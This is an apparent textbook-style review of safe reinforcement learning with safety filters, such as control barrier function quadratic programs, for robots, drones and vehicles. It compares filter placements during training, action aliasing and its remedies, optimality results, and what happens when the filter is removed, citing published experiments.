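Imitation requires a reference controller to copy, and gradient descent through rollouts requires a differentiable model. When a designer has neither, reinforcement learning (RL) can train the controller by trial and error. Models are difficult to build for a walking robot, whose feet hit the ground in ways that are hard to model, or for a car that shares the road with drivers whose reactions follow no known equation. In RL, the learner tries inputs, records the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts the network to collect more reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed. Walter and colleagues explain that standard RL algorithms estimate the gradient from these samples and assume no model of the system.

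The CBF-QP still needs a model, because its constraint contains L_f h and L_g h. But it only needs the part of the model that determines how the margin h changes. For a robot among fixed obstacles, that part describes the robot's own motion.

### Actor and critic

Most RL algorithms for continuous inputs train two networks. The actor is the controller π_θ. The critic Q(x, u) estimates the return, which is the total reward that follows if the system receives input u in state x and the controller takes over afterwards. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. When an input u takes the system from x to x′ and earns the reward r, the learner moves Q(x, u) towards

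r + γ·Q(x′, u′),

where u′ is the controller's input at x′. If the controller is deterministic, the learner then changes its weights in the direction

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ∇_u Q(x, u).

The slope ∇_u Q measures how an input affects everything that follows. Rollout training computes that effect by backward recursion, using the derivatives of f and g, but here the critic learns it from data. The data also include the effects of later corrections, so the learner doesn't need the derivative ∂P/∂x. For example, if extra speed now leads to hard braking a second later, the rewards reflect the braking.

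### Two places for the filter

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training with the filter active.

In the filter-in-environment arrangement, the learner treats the filter as part of the unknown system. It proposes û, the filter applies u = P(x, û), and the learner records the result as the consequence of û. The critic is therefore a function of the proposed input, and the actor's update is

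(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ∇_û Q(x, û).

This needs no derivative of the filter and no change to the RL algorithm.

In the filter-in-policy arrangement, the filter is the last layer of the actor. The critic is a function of the applied input, and its training target also uses the corrected input at the next state, r + γ·Q(x′, P(x′, û′)). The actor's update passes through the filter:

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ(∂P/∂û)ᵀ∇_u Q(x, u).

Putting the filter in the policy is the RL version of training through a projection layer. It takes more computation than putting the filter in the environment. Both arrangements solve one quadratic program per time step, but with the filter in the policy, the learner also has to solve and differentiate a batch of quadratic programs at every actor update.

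Which input the learner stores also depends on the algorithm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current controller's behaviour, must store the proposed input. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other controllers' data, so they may store the applied input instead, as if an expert had chosen it.

### Early safety layers

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, put a quadratic program after a neural network that controlled an industrial arm with six joints. It enforced 36 limits on the joints and 20 collision constraints. Each collision constraint limits how fast a distance d may shrink:

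ḋ ≥ −ξ(d − d_m)/(d_M − d_m).

Here d_m is the smallest allowed distance, d_M is the distance at which the constraint switches on, and ξ is a positive constant. With h = d − d_m, this is the CBF condition with a linear α.

The layer was differentiable, but Pham and colleagues left training through it to future work. They compared training an on-policy algorithm on the inputs the network proposed, the inputs the layer corrected, or both. In simulation, the arm needed 5,350 episodes to reach an average reward of 700 without the layer, and it kept colliding. With the layer, learning from the proposed inputs took 4,950 episodes and caused no collisions. Learning only from the corrected inputs failed. Pham and colleagues think these inputs were too far from the network's own proposals to represent its behaviour, which fits the rule that on-policy algorithms should learn from the current policy's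 own actions. The best method took 3,250 episodes. It updated the network twice, first on the proposed inputs with a penalty for violating constraints, then on the corrected inputs with the ordinary reward.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided both the solver and the hand-written model. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random inputs and trained a small network to predict how each input would change a safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall, one time step later. The prediction is linear in the input, so if at most one constraint is active, the correction is the closed-form filter with a learned vector in place of L_g h.

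Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. With the layer, none of the ten training runs on any task violated a constraint. On the spaceship tasks, training converged only with the layer, because without it crashes ended the runs before the spaceship could find the target. The layer has no proof of safety. Its prediction can be wrong, and the constraint covers only the next time step, so a heavy object could reach a wall too fast to stop. They dealt with this by starting the corrections slightly early.

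### Where the two arrangements agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. Either way, the state leads to a proposed input, the filter turns it into an applied input, and the system returns a new state and a reward. A learner with the filter in its environment can still reproduce any safe controller, because it can propose that controller's inputs and the filter will pass them unchanged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that training eventually reaches.

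An equal optimum says little about training, which rarely reaches it. For one family of algorithms, though, Markgraf and colleagues prove that training itself is identical. These algorithms use a stochastic actor, which draws its proposal from a probability distribution π(û|x), and a critic V(x) that depends only on the state. The actor's update is the average of

A·∇_θ log π(û|x),

which makes a proposal more likely if its advantage A is positive. The advantage measures how much better things went than the critic expected. The algorithms estimate it by adding up, with decreasing weights, terms of the form

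δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x).

No input appears in δ, so δ is the same whether the learner's action is defined as the proposed input û or the applied input u. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed in 2020 that the distribution of the proposed input also gives a correct gradient, even though the filter concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe inputs and the distribution of the applied input has no convenient formula. Two learners that start with the same weights and receive the same data therefore stay identical at every update.

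Differentiating the filter brings no benefit with such an algorithm, for example advantage actor-critic (A2C). The proof does not cover PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), two popular algorithms that modify the basic gradient.

### Action aliasing

With a deterministic actor, the two arrangements differ, but both suffer from action aliasing. A projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe input. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward, so the data do not show which ones were closer to being safe.

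Consider the planar robot that touches the round obstacle at (3, 0), where the filter requires u₁ ≥ 0. Proposals of (−0.01, 2), (−1, 2) and (−50, 2) all become (0, 2). Suppose that the return from an applied velocity there is

Q(u) = −(u₁ − 1)² − (u₂ − 2)²,

so that the best choice is (1, 2), which backs away from the obstacle while moving sideways. The network currently proposes (−1, 0), and the filter applies (0, 0).

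With the filter in the environment, an exact critic for unsafe proposals is −1 − (û₂ − 2)². It doesn't depend on û₁, and its gradient at û₂ = 0 is (0, 4). Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

With the filter in the policy, the critic's slope at the applied input is (2, 4), so it correctly favours backing away. The derivative of the projection then removes the first entry:

[0 0; 0 1]·(2, 4) = (0, 4).

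This matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it maps some nonzero vectors to zero. Researchers call the result the zero-gradient problem.

The two gradients are equal, as they always are with exact critics, by the chain rule. Both learners end up proposing (−1, 2). The robot then moves at (0, 2) and gets a return of −1, although 0 is possible. The losses are greater at a corner of the safe inputs, where the projection's derivative is zero and neither learner gets any gradient.

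Critics are inexact in practice, which helps only the learner with the filter in the environment. Its ideal critic has a kink at û₁ = 0, with slope 0 on the unsafe side and 2 on the safe side. A neural network tends to round off the kink, which leaves a small slope towards safety just outside the boundary. With the filter in the policy, the zero in the matrix removes the first entry regardless of the critic's accuracy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage when the filter is in the policy.

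### Three remedies

The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

r − w‖û − u‖².

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty on the filter's corrections. The critic's gradient then points towards actions that lead to smaller corrections, now and later in the episode. In principle the penalty does not reduce the best achievable performance, because the best controller can propose inputs that the filter leaves unchanged. During training, however, random exploration pushes some proposals over the boundary of the inputs the filter allows. If the best input lies on that boundary, the penalty can move the policy away from it.

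A penalty in the reward can't repair the filter-in-policy arrangement, because its effect on the actor would still pass through the rank-deficient matrix. Earlier work added a term to the actor's loss instead. This per-sample loss is w‖û − u‖² at each sampled state, and the derivative of the squared distance to a convex set is twice the correction. The actor's update becomes

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ[(∂P/∂û)ᵀ∇_u Q(x, u) − 2w(û − u)].

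The correction û − u points in a direction that the projection has removed, so the new term restores that direction. For the robot's proposal of (−1, 2) and w = 0.5, it adds (1, 0), which moves the proposal towards the safe inputs.

The pull weakens as the correction shrinks and disappears at the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the per-sample loss can therefore bring a proposal to the boundary but not into the interior, where the best velocity (1, 2) lies. It also ignores corrections at later time steps. They propose a second critic, Q_pen(x, û), which learns the total of present and future penalties from the target

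w‖û − u‖² + γ·Q_pen(x′, û′).

The actor's update is then

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ[(∂P/∂û)ᵀ∇_u Q(x, u) − ∇_û Q_pen(x, û)].

This penalty critic depends on the proposed input, so its gradient does not pass through the filter. In the illustrations, it brought proposals into the interior, where the filter is inactive and the ordinary gradient takes over.

### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested all of this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, steering a point mass past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Three of the safeguards kept the system inside a precomputed or specified set of safe states, and the one for the point-mass task used a set of safe inputs computed at each step. None of them was a CBF, but all were projections onto convex sets, so the analysis of aliasing applies to them as well as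 to the CBF-QP.

The deterministic algorithm was TD3, an actor-critic method with two critics. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, over seven training runs with ten test episodes each. For each remedy, it shows the return for the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2. The last column gives the training time of the plain filter-in-policy version as a multiple of that of the plain filter-in-environment version.

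| Task | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, per-sample loss | In policy, penalty critic | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

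Without remedies, the filter-in-policy version was clearly worse on three tasks and about equal on the pendulum. Several of its training runs never converged. Both remedies raised its average return on every task. In Markgraf and colleagues' significance tests, at least one repaired version matched or beat the penalised filter-in-environment version on each task.

Which remedy worked better depended on where the best inputs lay. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The best safe input is therefore usually on the boundary of the safe set, so the per-sample loss is enough. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks, where good behaviour often lies inside the set, away from the boundary.

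The comparison somewhat favours the filter-in-policy arrangement, which had two remedies with four weights each, against four weights for its competitor. Markgraf and colleagues then picked the best by test return. The returns also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the navigation task. A designer with limited computing time could train the filter-in-environment version several times as long, or try more settings. The filter-in-policy version's extra training time comes largely from cvxpylayers, so a faster solver would narrow the gap.

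A reward penalty does not reliably help either. On the pendulum and energy tasks, every penalty weight tested made the filter-in-environment TD3 learner perform worse.

With A2C, the plain versions of both arrangements gave identical returns, as the theory predicts. Adding a penalty raised the return from −177 to −25 on the pendulum and from −66 to −50 on the quadrotor, but barely changed it on the energy task. On the navigation task, a penalty with w = 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56 and increased the filter's interventions from 57 to 100 per episode, although it was meant to reduce them. Plain A2C also did better on navigation than any version of TD3, so the choice of algorithm can matter more than where the filter is placed.

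### When corrections are abrupt

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result for the plain filter-in-policy arrangement. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, trained SAC through a differentiable CBF-QP. Their system contains an unknown disturbance, which they estimate from data with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also reports its own uncertainty. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for the worst disturbance d in the estimated set D:

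L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) + min_{d∈D} ∇h·d ≥ 0.

They compared this with SAC learning from its proposed inputs, with the same kind of filter in the environment. No run violated a constraint.

For a unicycle among round obstacles, all methods learned the task. Differentiating the filter helped only slightly, and generating extra training data from the partly learned model helped more. In the second task, the learner drives the fourth of five cars in a line and tries to use as little acceleration as possible. Differentiating the filter made learning much faster here, while the learner with the plain filter in the environment failed to find a useful controller in several of its ten runs. Emam and colleagues attribute the difference to the filter's corrections, which are smooth around round obstacles but can involve sudden, hard braking or acceleration in the car task. When the learner treats the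 filter as part of the environment, these sudden corrections amount to sharp changes in the dynamics, which are difficult to learn.

This seems to conflict with the TD3 results, especially since the car has only one input, so a correction blocks its gradient completely. One possible reason is that SAC samples its proposals at random. Some samples at a given state may need no correction and still provide a gradient, whereas TD3's actor makes only one proposal per state. The tasks and filters also differ, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

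Training through the filter can also make a controller depend on the obstacle layout it trained with. Emam and colleagues tested the trained unicycle controllers in 200 new obstacle layouts, updating the filter's constraints to match. The controller trained through the filter reached the goal in 17% of the layouts, compared with 21% for the baseline trained with the filter in the environment. The critic had learned to assign low values to areas around the original obstacles, which were absent from the new layouts.

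The solution is to leave the correction out of the critic's target, which becomes r + γ·Q(x′, û′), where û′ is the uncorrected proposal at the next state. The filter still corrects every input that the robot receives. This change raised the success rate to 63%, compared with 81% for a controller trained without obstacles. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, it raised the rate from 52% to 69%. A designer who expects the constraints to change therefore has a reason to leave part of the filter's effect out of training, although the resulting controller plans less well around any particular set of obstacles.

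### A learned margin for a walking robot

All these filters look one step ahead, but a robot that stumbles may fall only several steps later. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a network h to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for a fixed number of future steps. The filter then uses a discrete-time form of the CBF condition,

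h(x′) − h(x) + α(h(x) − c) ≥ 0,

where c > 0 is a safety margin. There is only one constraint, so the correction has a closed form. They train with PPO and add an anticipation loss that teaches the actor to need fewer corrections.

In simulation, this robot withstood pushes, noisy inputs and uneven ground better than robots trained with ordinary PPO or with PPO and a more conventional learned barrier. A longer prediction horizon caught more of the delayed failures but was harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious. The filter reduces falls but does not rule them out, because h is a prediction.

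### Training drones with a predictive filter

In their experiments with the Crazyflie drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues put the filter in the environment during PPO training. They also subtracted w‖û − u‖² from the reward and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a solution. The baselines trained without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation. Every controller flew with the filter in the tests reported here.

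In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight that lay partly outside the permitted region, and the maximum possible return was 250. The real Crazyflie flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum possible return was 375. In the last column, lower values mean less chattering.

| Training | Simulated return | Simulated training steps with a violation | Real return | Input change in real flight |
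|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% | 263.5 | 237 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% | not flown | not flown |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 74.5% | 311.7 | 144 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% | 316.1 | 200 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 305.5 | 154 |

Training with the filter raised the return by 7% in simulation and 20% in real flight compared with a baseline that had no filter and no penalty. Compared with a baseline that had a well-chosen penalty, the gain was only about 2% in simulation, far less than the spread between runs, and about 1% in real flight. The penalised baseline also flew more smoothly than the best filtered controller. As in the car-following comparison, much of the filter's apparent benefit came from comparing it with a poorly trained baseline.

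The clearest gain is safety during training, which matters most to someone who wants to train on a physical machine. The filter cut violations from at least 67% of the simulated training steps to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter relax its constraints slightly when it had no exact solution.

The fastest learner trained with the filter also needed 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest baseline to pass a return of 200. Part of this reduction came from the safe starting states, which sped up learning considerably in a separate test. In simulation, however, each step took about five times as long with the filter, so reaching 200 took nearly three times as much computing time. In the more detailed simulator used for the real drone, the filter added only about 15% to the time per step. A CBF-QP would usually be faster than the predictive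 filter, but the designer would first have to find a valid barrier.

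## Does the filter limit performance, and can it be removed after training

The drone controllers trained with a filter performed at least as well as those trained without one, although many researchers have expected hard safety constraints during training to lower a controller's final performance.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, gave a reason for this expectation. In Q-learning, the learner has no separate actor and picks the input with the highest estimated return Q(x, u). If that input is unsafe, the closest safe input need not be the best safe one. Suppose the robot touches the round obstacle at (3, 0), where the filter requires u₁ ≥ 0, and the return is

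Q(u) = −(u₁ + 1)² − (u₁ + u₂ − 2)².

The best input overall is (−1, 3). The filter changes it to (0, 3), which has a return of −2, but the safe input (0, 2) has a higher return of −1. Gros and colleagues recommend maximising Q directly over the safe inputs.

A related objection applies to shields, which reject unsafe actions until the learner draws a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner with a shield may miss the best policy even if the shield judges every action correctly, because the learner ignores the rejected draws and updates as if the accepted action had come straight from its own distribution.

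Both arguments apply to learning algorithms that don't account for the filter's correction. They don't show that the best controller under a filter is worse than the best safe controller.

### The optimality theorem

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that the two are equally good if the filter is perfect. Their system moves in discrete time steps, possibly with random disturbances, and must never enter certain failure states. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever without failure. For each state x in Ω, let S(x) be the set of inputs after which the next state is certain to be in Ω. A perfect filter φ has two properties at every such state:

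- φ(x, û) is in S(x) for every proposed input û.
- φ(x, û) = û whenever û is already in S(x).

A perfect filter intervenes only when the proposed input could take the system out of Ω. It can then return any safe input, such as braking, even if another safe input is closer to the proposed one.

The theorem assumes that training starts inside Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the dynamics nor the rewards change over time. It makes three claims about a learner with a perfect filter in its environment:

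1. The system never leaves Ω during training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. If a learning algorithm provably converges on ordinary problems of this kind, it also converges with the filter in place.
3. If the learned controller's return is within ε of the best possible under the filter, then the controller and filter together are within ε of the best controller that never fails.

The third claim follows from the Bellman equation for the best achievable return V under the filter:

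V(x) = max over û of { r(x, φ(x, û)) + γ·E[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the state that follows when the system receives φ(x, û). As û ranges over all inputs, φ(x, û) ranges over exactly the set S(x). The first property of the filter rules out anything outside S(x), and the second ensures that every member of S(x) appears. The equation is therefore the same as

V(x) = max over u in S(x) of { r(x, u) + γ·E[V(x′)] },

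which describes the best controller that never fails. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. The restriction to S(x) excludes no safe controller, because any other input might take the system out of Ω, and no controller can rule out failure from there.

Oh and colleagues compare the filtered learner with every controller that never fails, including those that a more restrictive filter would block, whereas Markgraf and colleagues compared two placements of the same filter.

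The second claim is weaker in practice because it relies on convergence proofs for idealised algorithms, such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, and these proofs assume enough exploration. Training a deep network has no such guarantee, and action aliasing can still slow it down or stop it early.

### Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car with two driven wheels, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark collection. In the Goal task, the car must reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

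The benchmark doesn't provide equations of motion, so they learned the filter by reinforcement learning. They trained a fallback controller to avoid failure and a value function to predict whether that controller would succeed, then used both to build two filters. The value-based filter switches to the fallback controller whenever the value function rates the proposed input as unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed input followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and passes the input only if the car comes almost to a stop without failing. A stationary car is safe in both tasks, so this check doesn't depend on the accuracy of the value function.

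Over five random seeds, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. The baselines were ordinary SAC, with episodes that ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Both filters matched or exceeded the baselines' final returns. In the Circle task, the rollout-based filter gave the highest return and the fastest learning.

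The theorem can't explain that higher return, because the best unfiltered controller is always at least as good as the best filtered one. The baselines must have stopped short of their optimum. The filter probably helped by preventing wall collisions that would have ended the car's episodes. The results show that filtering did not hurt performance in these tasks, but they don't show that any of the controllers was optimal.

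The figure of zero also applies only to training the task controller. Training the fallback controller took another 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for Circle. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks as long as the robot and the failure states stay the same.

### What a CBF filter costs for good

A filter built from a CBF is usually not perfect, because its safe set may be smaller than Ω and because α prevents fast approaches to the boundary even when the system could still stop in time.

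The car-following barrier h = d − 1.8v shows how a barrier can exclude safe states. At 30 m/s it requires a gap of 54 metres, but with full braking the car needs only 19.6 metres to slow to the lead car's speed. If the only requirement is to avoid a collision, the barrier excludes more than 34 metres of usable road. A steeper α can't recover them, because it doesn't move the boundary h = 0. If the 1.8-second rule is itself the requirement, the car isn't allowed to use that road anyway, so excluding it loses nothing.

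A robot that drives towards a wall at up to 1 m/s and can stop instantly illustrates the second problem. With a perfect filter, it can go from 5 metres away to within 5 centimetres of the wall in 4.95 seconds. With α(h) = h, it has to slow down over the last metre and takes 7.0 seconds. No network can shorten this, because every faster approach violates the CBF condition. With α(h) = 10h, the time falls to 4.97 seconds.

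Let J_safe be the return of the best safe controller, J_filter the best return achievable through a given filter, and J_added the return of a particular network with that filter added after training. The total loss splits into two parts:

J_safe − J_added = (J_safe − J_filter) + (J_filter − J_added).

Training the network through the filter can reduce only the second part. To reduce the first, the designer has to change h or α, or learn α along with the controller.

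Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report numbers in *FAITH* that allow a rough estimate of both parts. Their test system is a point on a line with position p and an acceleration between −1 and 1. It must keep |p| ≤ 1, but the reward is highest at p = 2 and p = −2, so the best safe behaviour is to go quickly to p = 1 or p = −1 and stop there. They trained controllers with PPO, using several filters.

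| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Trained through an exact CBF | −219.40 | 100% |
| Trained through a simplified CBF, α = 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Trained through a simplified CBF, α = 3 | −187.46 | 0% |
| Trained through a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Trained without the learned filter, then run with it | −230.45 | 97.5% |

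The exact CBF barely lowers performance, so a CBF filter can come very close to a perfect one when the designer knows the largest safe set. The simplified CBF treats velocity as if the controller could set it directly. It lowers performance by about 22 points even though the controller trained through it, and this loss belongs to the first part.

The simplified filter fails at α = 3 because it ignores the limit on acceleration. It caps the speed towards an edge at α times the remaining distance. At a distance of 0.5, full braking can stop the point before the edge from a speed of up to 1. The cap at that distance is 0.25 with α = 0.5, which is needlessly slow, and 1.5 with α = 3, which is too fast to stop in time. The return at α = 3 is high because the point leaves the safe region and the reward is larger outside it.

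The last two rows give an estimate of the second part. Training through the learned filter raised the return by about 10 points. On a version of the Circle task, it raised the return from 9.0 to 19.2. These gains may partly come from changes in the filter itself, because Zhang and colleagues trained it alongside the controller, and the controller that ignored the filter added more unsafe actions to the training data.

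They also simulated a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, walking near areas reserved for people. Here they added the simplified CBF after training, so the losses include both parts.

| Controller | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Simplified CBF, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Simplified CBF, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simplified CBF, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
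| Simplified CBF, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Trained through a learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At α = 0, the filter forbids the robot from reducing its safety margin, and the return is 14% lower than without the filter. Raising α to 1 recovers most of this loss but increases the number of unsafe episodes from 2 to about 12 out of 4,096. The learned filter matches the return at α = 1 and the safety at α = 0, but it has no formal guarantee because it only approximates a perfect filter.

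### Playing to win with the same filter

The optimality theorem requires the same filter in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games in which two robots compete, and tests the effect of adding the filter only after training.

Exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent can push a player's result below the value of the game. In a zero-sum game like this one, it is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game. Otherwise, a player that could gain by switching to another safe strategy could propose the same inputs in the filtered game, where the filter would pass them unchanged, and gain there too. This proof doesn't cover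 an opponent that is willing to break the safety rules.

In the experiments, two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots play on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the players against each other with the filter as part of the environment, and kept the filter on during play.

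They compared these players with four baselines that learned safety and tactics together, each tested with and without the same filter during play. One baseline ended the episode at a violation, one received a penalty, and two kept violations within a limit, one using CPO and the other an adaptive penalty. In the table's second game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Every method played 31,200 games of each kind.

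| Training | Filter during play | Wins, symmetric game | Safe, symmetric game | Wins, attack and defence | Safe, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
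| Fixed penalty | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| CPO | No | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made the baselines about as safe as the players that had trained with it, but the baselines still won far less often. In the attack and defence game, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three baselines by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these players had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing inputs that it had to override.

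These results count against the general advice in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) to use soft penalties during training and a hard filter in deployment. The fixed-penalty baseline with an added filter follows that approach. In the symmetric game, it was nearly as safe as the players trained with the filter, but its win rate was 23 percentage points lower.

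The exploitability figures are less conclusive. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against the players trained with the filter, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 against the baselines. Wu and colleagues chose the strongest opponent from the nine methods in the tournament, and an opponent trained specifically to exploit a player might do better. The baselines' opponents also included the players trained with the filter, which were by far the strongest in the tournament and so faced only weaker methods themselves.

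About one game in ten still ended with a safety violation by the player that had trained with the filter, so the filter was far from perfect. It is an open question how close to an equilibrium a player can get with an imperfect filter.

Wu and colleagues also had the robots play against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in 7 attacks, with 2 safety violations, and defended successfully in 7 trials, with 1 violation. The best baseline, which played without a filter, scored in 5 attacks, with 4 violations, and defended successfully in 6 trials, with 2 violations. These differences of one or two trials could easily be due to chance.

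### Taking the filter away

A designer may want to remove the filter after training, to save computation or because the robot can't measure the quantities the filter requires. The optimality theorem doesn't justify this, because action aliasing means that the best controller under the filter may still propose unsafe inputs. For example, the car that always outputs full throttle is safe only with the filter.

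In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how often controllers come to depend on a filter. Some of their filters correct the input using barrier conditions, and others switch to a backup controller at the last moment. The table gives success rates for PPO agents trained with one of the switching filters, averaged over ten seeds.

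| Task | Penalty for interventions | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Controllers' dependence on the filter varied with the task and the random seed. Penalising the filter's interventions made dependence less common but didn't prevent it. Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable way to get a controller that works without a filter was to train it without one and penalise violations. Filters that intervened only at the last moment left the agent more freedom to explore, and filters with an explicitly defined safe set produced the controllers that performed best once the filter was removed.

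*CBF-RL*, by Lizhi Yang and colleagues at Caltech, is a training method designed for removing the filter. During training in simulation, the closed-form CBF filter corrects every proposal, and the reward includes the extra term

min(∇h·û + αh, 0) + exp(−‖û − u‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here û is the proposed velocity, u is the corrected one, and α is a constant. The first part is negative when the proposal violates the CBF condition, with a magnitude proportional to the violation. The second part falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction gets larger. With σ = 0.5, a robot touching an obstacle gets a total of about −0.14 for proposing to drive into it at 0.1 m/s, and about −1.98 for proposing 1 m/s. The learner therefore receives a different signal for each proposal, despite action aliasing.

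The Caltech team tested the parts of the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a square area with randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 test layouts.

| Training | With filter in use | Without filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

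When the filter was removed, the robot trained with the filter alone did worse than the robot trained with neither the filter nor the extra reward. The reward term accounts for nearly all the success without a filter, since the gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is within the chance variation of 1,000 trials. The filter's contribution was clearer when the team added random errors to the robot's velocity in training. The robot trained with both parts then reached the goal without a filter in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the robot trained with the reward term alone. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training runs. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

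The team then trained controllers for the 12 leg joints of a real Unitree G1 and ran them without a filter. One barrier measured the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The other measured how far the moving foot was from the front of the next stair, so that the robot wouldn't catch its toe. The robot walked around obstacles even when following its commands would have caused a collision. Without seeing the stairs, it climbed wooden ones 14 cm high and outdoor concrete ones 14 and 15 cm high. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, on which a controller trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet, which may explain part of the difference. The team reports no success counts for the real robot, so these trials show only that the method can work on hardware.

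Removing the filter means the robot doesn't have to compute the barrier at every step. It also avoids corrections based on noisy position estimates, which *CBF-RL* gives as a reason for not using a filter on the real robot. But it also removes the safety guarantee, because both the forward invariance theorem and the bound that *CBF-RL* proves for discrete time steps assume a controller that always satisfies the CBF condition. If a network only tends to satisfy the condition, tests are the only evidence that it is safe. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 layouts. The closed-form correction takes very little computation, so removing it has little benefit for a robot that can reliably measure its distance from obstacles.

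## What the safety guarantee depends on

Yang and colleagues call a controller with a built-in layer safe by construction. This means that the applied input satisfies the CBF condition and the actuator limits at every state, whatever the network's weights are. For that to keep a real machine in its safe set, several other things must also be true:

- At every state the machine can reach, some input within the actuator limits satisfies the CBF condition.
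- The model behind L_f h and L_g h matches the machine.
- The controller updates often enough.
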